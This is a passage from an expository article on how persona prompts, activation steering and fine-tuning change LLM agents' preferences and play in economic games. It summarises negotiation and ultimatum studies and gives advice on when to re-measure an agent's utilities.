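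Cooperation also changed between model generations. It fell among OpenAI's Mini models, from 50 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 39 percent in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6 percent in GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 percent in Gemini 2.0 to about 28 percent in Gemini 2.5 and 57 percent in Gemini 3. These are the fairest comparisons in the data, because all six models faced the same range of opponents. A company that upgraded from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini and relied on the old model's cooperation rate would have overestimated the new model's rate by 44 percentage points.

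## Personas, instructions and fine-tuning

A company can change how its agent plays by editing only the prompt. If the edit changes the agent's preferences, a utility function measured under the old prompt no longer describes that agent. On this view, a utility function describes a model together with its prompt, and if either changes, a forecaster has to measure again or show that the change makes no difference.

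Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B, choose which of two tasks to complete. The 6,000 tasks included maths problems, everyday requests and harmful ones. The researchers fitted utilities to the choices, much as Mazeika and colleagues did, and repeated the procedure with personas in the prompt. The utilities of an "evil" persona correlated at −0.15 with those of the default assistant, so forecasts of the evil persona's choices based on the assistant's utilities would have been slightly worse than chance.

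Noise can't produce a reversal like this, because the option with the higher utility is still more likely to be chosen at any positive precision. Noise also makes a model's choices vary under a single prompt, whereas two personas can differ even when each one's choices never vary.

A researcher who ignores the prompt can mistake differences between prompts for noise in the agents' choices. Suppose half of a company's agents have a prompt that makes them always offer 10 dollars, and the other half have one that makes them always offer 50. The pooled offers average 30 dollars and vary widely. A researcher who fitted a single player's behavior to them would infer that the player is very noisy, although no agent ever varies its offer.

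A model seems to reuse some of its internal representation of "preferred" across personas, even though the prompt changes what it prefers. Gilg and colleagues trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, to predict the default assistant's utilities. When they applied the same probe to activations under the evil persona, its predictions correlated at 0.24 with that persona's utilities. When Gemma had to choose between two tasks, adding the probe's direction to one task's activations and subtracting it from the other's also controlled each persona's choice. A correlation of 0.24 is still far too weak for the probe to replace questioning the model again under a new persona.

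### Comparing personas, models and repeated runs

To find out how much the prompt matters in a particular game, a researcher can have several models play it under several personas, with many runs of each combination. Each offer then splits into parts:

$$y_{mpr} = \mu + M_m + P_p + I_{mp} + e_{mpr}$$

Here y is the offer model m makes under persona p in run r, and μ is the overall average offer. M is the model's effect, P is the persona's effect, I is the part of the persona's effect that is specific to that model, and e is the variation between repeated runs.

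Suppose model A offers 50 dollars under a neutral prompt and 20 as a tough negotiator, while model B offers 40 and 10. Repeated runs differ by about 3 dollars. The persona changes the offer more than the choice of model does, and both effects are larger than the noise. The persona also lowers both models' offers by 30 dollars, so a researcher could have predicted its effect on B from its effect on A. If B had offered 45 dollars as a tough negotiator, the interaction between model and persona would be large, and the researcher would have to measure every combination separately.

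Each average needs to include enough runs. If single offers have a standard deviation of 10 dollars, averages of four runs will differ by about 5 dollars through chance alone. The result also depends on the choice of personas. Comparing a saint with a villain will always make the persona's effect look large, so the comparison should use prompts that a company might really deploy.

### A price negotiation under seven prompts

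Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) ran most of this comparison in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*. In 1,737 negotiations, six models negotiated the price of an item that cost the seller 40 units of a fictional currency and was worth up to 60 to the buyer. Each player had one of six personas or, in the control condition, none. The players had ten turns to agree.

| Persona | Average price when selling | Average price when buying | Draws when selling | Draws when buying |
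|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 56.0 | 46.4 | 4% | 4% |
| Cunning | 55.1 | 47.0 | 5% | 2% |
| Selfish | 51.6 | 49.0 | 5% | 4% |
| Control | 47.5 | 51.0 | 9% | 8% |
| Desperate | 47.5 | 46.7 | 5% | 3% |
| Cooperative | 43.9 | 52.4 | 3% | 9% |
| Altruistic | 43.6 | 52.3 | 8% | 9% |

Competitive sellers got 8.4 units more than sellers without a persona, a large gain given that only 20 units separate the two sides' limits. Competitive buyers paid 4.6 units less than buyers without a persona. Altruistic sellers got about 4 units less than the same baseline, and altruistic buyers paid little more than 1 unit extra.

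The choice of persona mattered about as much as the choice of model. Among sellers, average prices had a standard deviation of 5.0 across personas and 6.1 across models. Among buyers, the figures were 2.6 and 2.5. Jeon and colleagues don't compare these differences with the variation between repeated runs. Six models with seven prompts each make 42 players, which gives 1,764 pairings of a seller with a buyer, so they must have played most pairings only once.

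Personas also affected some models more than others. On Jeon and colleagues' measure of how far personas moved the price, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 18.9 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 10.5. A company that tested a persona on one of these models would get a poor estimate of its effect on the other.

The effect on agreement is harder to interpret. Jeon and colleagues count both failed talks and deals at a price of exactly 50 as draws, and the draws in their results have an average price of 50. A low draw rate could therefore mean more deals or fewer even splits.

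The desperate persona lowered the price for buyers but made no difference for sellers. This may be an unintended result of the prompt's wording. In Jeon and colleagues' sample negotiation, the desperate seller's instructions tell it to plead to lower the amount it has to spend, which makes sense only for a buyer.

Several of these personas describe tactics more than goals. Telling a model to bargain aggressively can raise the price it gets without changing which price it prefers. Asking the model which outcomes it prefers would not reveal this change, even under the same persona.

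### Warmth and dominance

Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose setting an agent's traits on numerical scales and measuring how its negotiation results change. They recommend two traits, warmth (attention to the other side and the relationship) and dominance (pressing one's own interests). An agent might have a warmth of 80 out of 100 and a dominance of 60, a combination that people find hard to sustain. The article is a research agenda and contains no experiment.

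Most of the evidence on warmth and dominance comes from a competition that Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. In it, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations with one another. Another language model, GPT-4.5, rated how much each prompt emphasised the two traits.

Warm agents reached more deals, both when only price was at issue and when several issues allowed useful trades. Their counterparts also rated the experience more highly. But warm agents earned fewer points per deal. Dominant agents earned more points per deal but created less joint value. Dominance had no reliable effect on how often agents reached a deal.

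Warm agents may earn less per deal because they close harder deals, not because they bargain worse. Suppose a cold agent closes the five easiest of ten deals and gets 60 points from each. A warm agent gets the same from those five and also closes three harder deals for 30 points each. The warm agent averages only about 49 points per deal, but its total is 390 points, compared with 300 for the cold agent.

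All the agents ran on one small model, GPT-4o-mini, so these results can't show whether the traits work the same way in other models. The participants also chose their own wording, and people who write warm prompts may write better prompts in other ways. Vaccaro and Curhan warn that the effects may depend on the model, and that raising warmth from 60 to 70 may not change behaviour as much as raising it from 70 to 80.

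*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) offers some evidence that warmth leads to worse results in dispute resolution. Higher agreeableness predicted lower scores in every language model tested, while no personality trait predicted people's scores. GPT-4 and Gemini were also more likely to walk away when their assigned personality differed greatly from their partner's, which preferences over settlements would not explain.

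### Persona prompts and changes to activations

Persona prompts are an imprecise way to set a model's preferences. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) compared them with changes to the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. In its lottery task, the model chose between 50 tokens for certain and a 50 percent chance of a prize that varied in size. With no intervention, the model switched to the gamble when the prize reached about 125 tokens, which implies mild risk aversion (a coefficient r of 0.24).

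Describing the model as "barely" risky in the prompt had no effect, but describing it as "slightly" risky made it choose gambles with prizes of only 20 to 25 tokens over a certain 50 tokens. No attitude to risk can explain this, because even winning the gamble would pay less than the certain option. The model seems to have matched the word "risky" to the option that involved chance.

Examples worked no better. Fan and colleagues showed the model six sample answers with reasoning and varied how many took the gamble, from none to all. The switching point stayed between 97 and 101 tokens.

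Fan and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. Boosting two risk-related features moved the switching point gradually, to around 75 tokens with a moderate boost and 65 to 70 with a stronger one. A linear probe gave finer control, letting them set the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens with an average error of only about 2. But at the low end of that range, the probe has the same problem as the persona, since choosing a gamble that pays at most 30 over a guaranteed 50 doesn't show a taste for risk.

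In the ultimatum game, the model normally accepted offers above about 30 tokens out of 100. With an altruistic persona, it accepted offers of 10. Probes moved the threshold between 30 and 60, and sample answers with reasoning also worked in this game, shifting it from about 10 to 40. Fan and colleagues treat a willingness to accept low offers as altruism, but a purely selfish responder would also accept them. The experiment therefore shows that they can control which offers the model accepts, but it doesn't show which preference they changed.

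Steering is clearly the better way to produce a chosen amount of behaviour in the lottery, but it may not install a preference that predicts play elsewhere. Fan and colleagues tested each preference probe on the same task they used to train and calibrate it, so a model steered to switch at 75 tokens in the lottery might bid in an auction exactly as before. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which companies that rent a closed model don't have.

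### Training in a utility function

Fine-tuning offers a more direct test, because the researcher can write down a utility function, train the model on it and see whether it governs other games. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They used two functions:

$$u_{\text{self}} = \pi(x,y), \qquad u_{\text{moral}} = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

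Here π(x, y) is the player's expected payoff when it follows strategy x and expects the other player to follow y. The moral player also considers what it would earn if the other player copied its strategy, an idea that goes back to Immanuel Kant's principle of acting only on rules one could want everyone to follow. Lu and colleagues set κ, the weight on that second term, at 0.5.

The training data came from one game, a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. In one example, both players get 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 34. The training text uses rates from an earlier experiment with people, in which second players cooperated 28 percent of the time after the first player cooperated and 11 percent after the first player defected. At these rates, a selfish first player expects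 47 points from cooperating and 44 from defecting, so it cooperates. A selfish second player defects even if the first player cooperated, because 90 is more than 81.

The moral player cooperates in both roles. If everyone cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, each player would average 62 points across the two roles, compared with 81 if everyone cooperated in both. At a κ of 0.5, that difference outweighs the 9 points gained by defecting.

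Lu and colleagues trained a separate version of GPT-4o for each function, using 400 such examples per version with the reasoning written out. In most examples, the target player's best strategy differed from that of other types, such as altruists. The researchers then tested both versions on new prisoner's dilemmas and on simplified trust and ultimatum games, which were absent from the training data. Every decision in the trust and ultimatum games had only two options, such as an equal or an unequal split.

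| Player | Cooperates after cooperation | Returns money in the trust game | Proposes an equal split | Accepts an unequal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | 33% | 51% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 95% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-4o told to be self-interested | 100% | 97% | 85% | 95% |
| GPT-4o trained on self-interest | 0% | 55% | 100% | 56% |
| GPT-4o trained on the moral function | 89% | 88% | 100% | 49% |
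| o3-mini, no extra training | 1% | 0% | 2% | 100% |

Training on self-interest worked where prompting had failed, but mainly in the game used for training. A selfish player never returns money in the trust game, yet the trained model returned it 55 percent of the time. A version trained without cues about its identity returned money 9 percent of the time. That is a large difference for this choice, although Lu and colleagues say the identity cues had limited effects.

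In the ultimatum game, training GPT-4o on self-interest made it respond less like a selfish player. Rejection left the responder with 10 points, and every offer was worth at least 15, so a selfish player should always accept. When the split was 85 to 15, the original GPT-4o accepted 54 percent of the time and the model trained on self-interest never did. The moral version accepted that split 2 percent of the time and always proposed equal splits, although Lu and colleagues explain that a Kantian player would propose the unequal split and accept any offer. OpenAI's o3-mini, with no special training, played much more like a selfish player than the model trained on self-interest did.

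Even in the training game, the self-interested version cooperated every time it moved first, although defection was more profitable given its stated beliefs. Lu and colleagues suspect it learned this from the examples they selected, because cooperation was the best first move in many of them. The model may have learned which answers were common as well as how to calculate them.

Lu and colleagues also tested the two versions outside these games. In one scenario, a self-driving car must sacrifice either its passengers or 20 pedestrians. On a scale of 0 to 100, the self-interested version's willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives was 87.5 when the other passenger was a coworker and 20 when the other passenger was a relative. Lu and colleagues interpret this as self-interest responding to personal stakes. But the function contains only the player's own payoff, and the player is in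 the car both times, so the player should prefer the car that protects its passengers in both cases. Willingness to buy that car was instead 1 with a coworker and 0 with a relative.

In the other test, two copies of a model repeatedly set prices for competing products. Two selfish sellers who considered only the current round would charge 1.47, and a monopolist would charge 1.93. The moral function predicts about 1.71, because a seller who imagines its rival copying its price sees a benefit in charging more. With a prompt that stressed long-run profit, the self-interested version averaged 1.73 and the moral version 1.64. With a prompt that mentioned the gains from undercutting, they averaged 1.47 and 1.44. The moral version charged less than the self-interested version under both prompts, although its function implies that it should charge more, at least if both versions consider only the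 current round.

Changing the prompt moved each version's price by 0.20 to 0.25, while the two versions differed by less than 0.10 under the same prompt. With only three runs per condition, the small differences between versions are uncertain, but the effect of the prompt is clear. The prompt still needs to be specified after fine-tuning.

### When to measure again

Instructing or training a model to have a particular utility has an advantage over relying on its default preferences, because the forecaster knows the target before play begins. When Abels and colleagues gave models personas that spelled out what to care about, the preferences inferred from play followed the instructions closely. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned models to have chosen attitudes to risk, and the models reproduced those attitudes on new portfolios. An instructed or trained utility probably predicts better than a default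 one when the new decision closely resembles the ones the instructions or training data describe.

Outside that range, the label is only a hypothesis about how the model will play. A "risk-averse" persona lowered bids in second-price auctions, where risk aversion should not affect bids, and training on self-interest made GPT-4o refuse money. In both cases, predictions based on the label would have been wrong.

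An analyst should therefore elicit preferences again whenever the deployed prompt adds a role, goal or client that the original measurements lacked. Switching models also calls for new measurements, even if the prompt stays the same, because the same persona can affect two models very differently. Fine-tuning calls for them too, even when it is on a different game. The new questions should use the same reasoning settings as the deployment and follow its full prompt, since a shortened version may leave out a sentence that affects the model's preferences.

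For a small edit to the prompt, a spot check may be enough. The analyst can take 20 or 30 comparisons that were close under the old prompt and run each one many times under both prompts. If the answers differ between the prompts no more than they do between repeated runs of the same prompt, the analyst can keep the old utilities. Some of the comparisons should concern preferences that the prompt doesn't mention, because models may fall back on their defaults there. Cook and colleagues found that demographic personas had little effect on six of the seven models they tested, so adding an age or a home town will often pass this check. The exception was Gemma 3, which would have failed it.

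A new questionnaire won't help much if the prompt tells the agent to maximise a stated payoff, and practice games will reveal more. The same is true if the prompt prescribes tactics, such as opening high or refusing the first offer, because the agent may follow them regardless of its elicited preferences.
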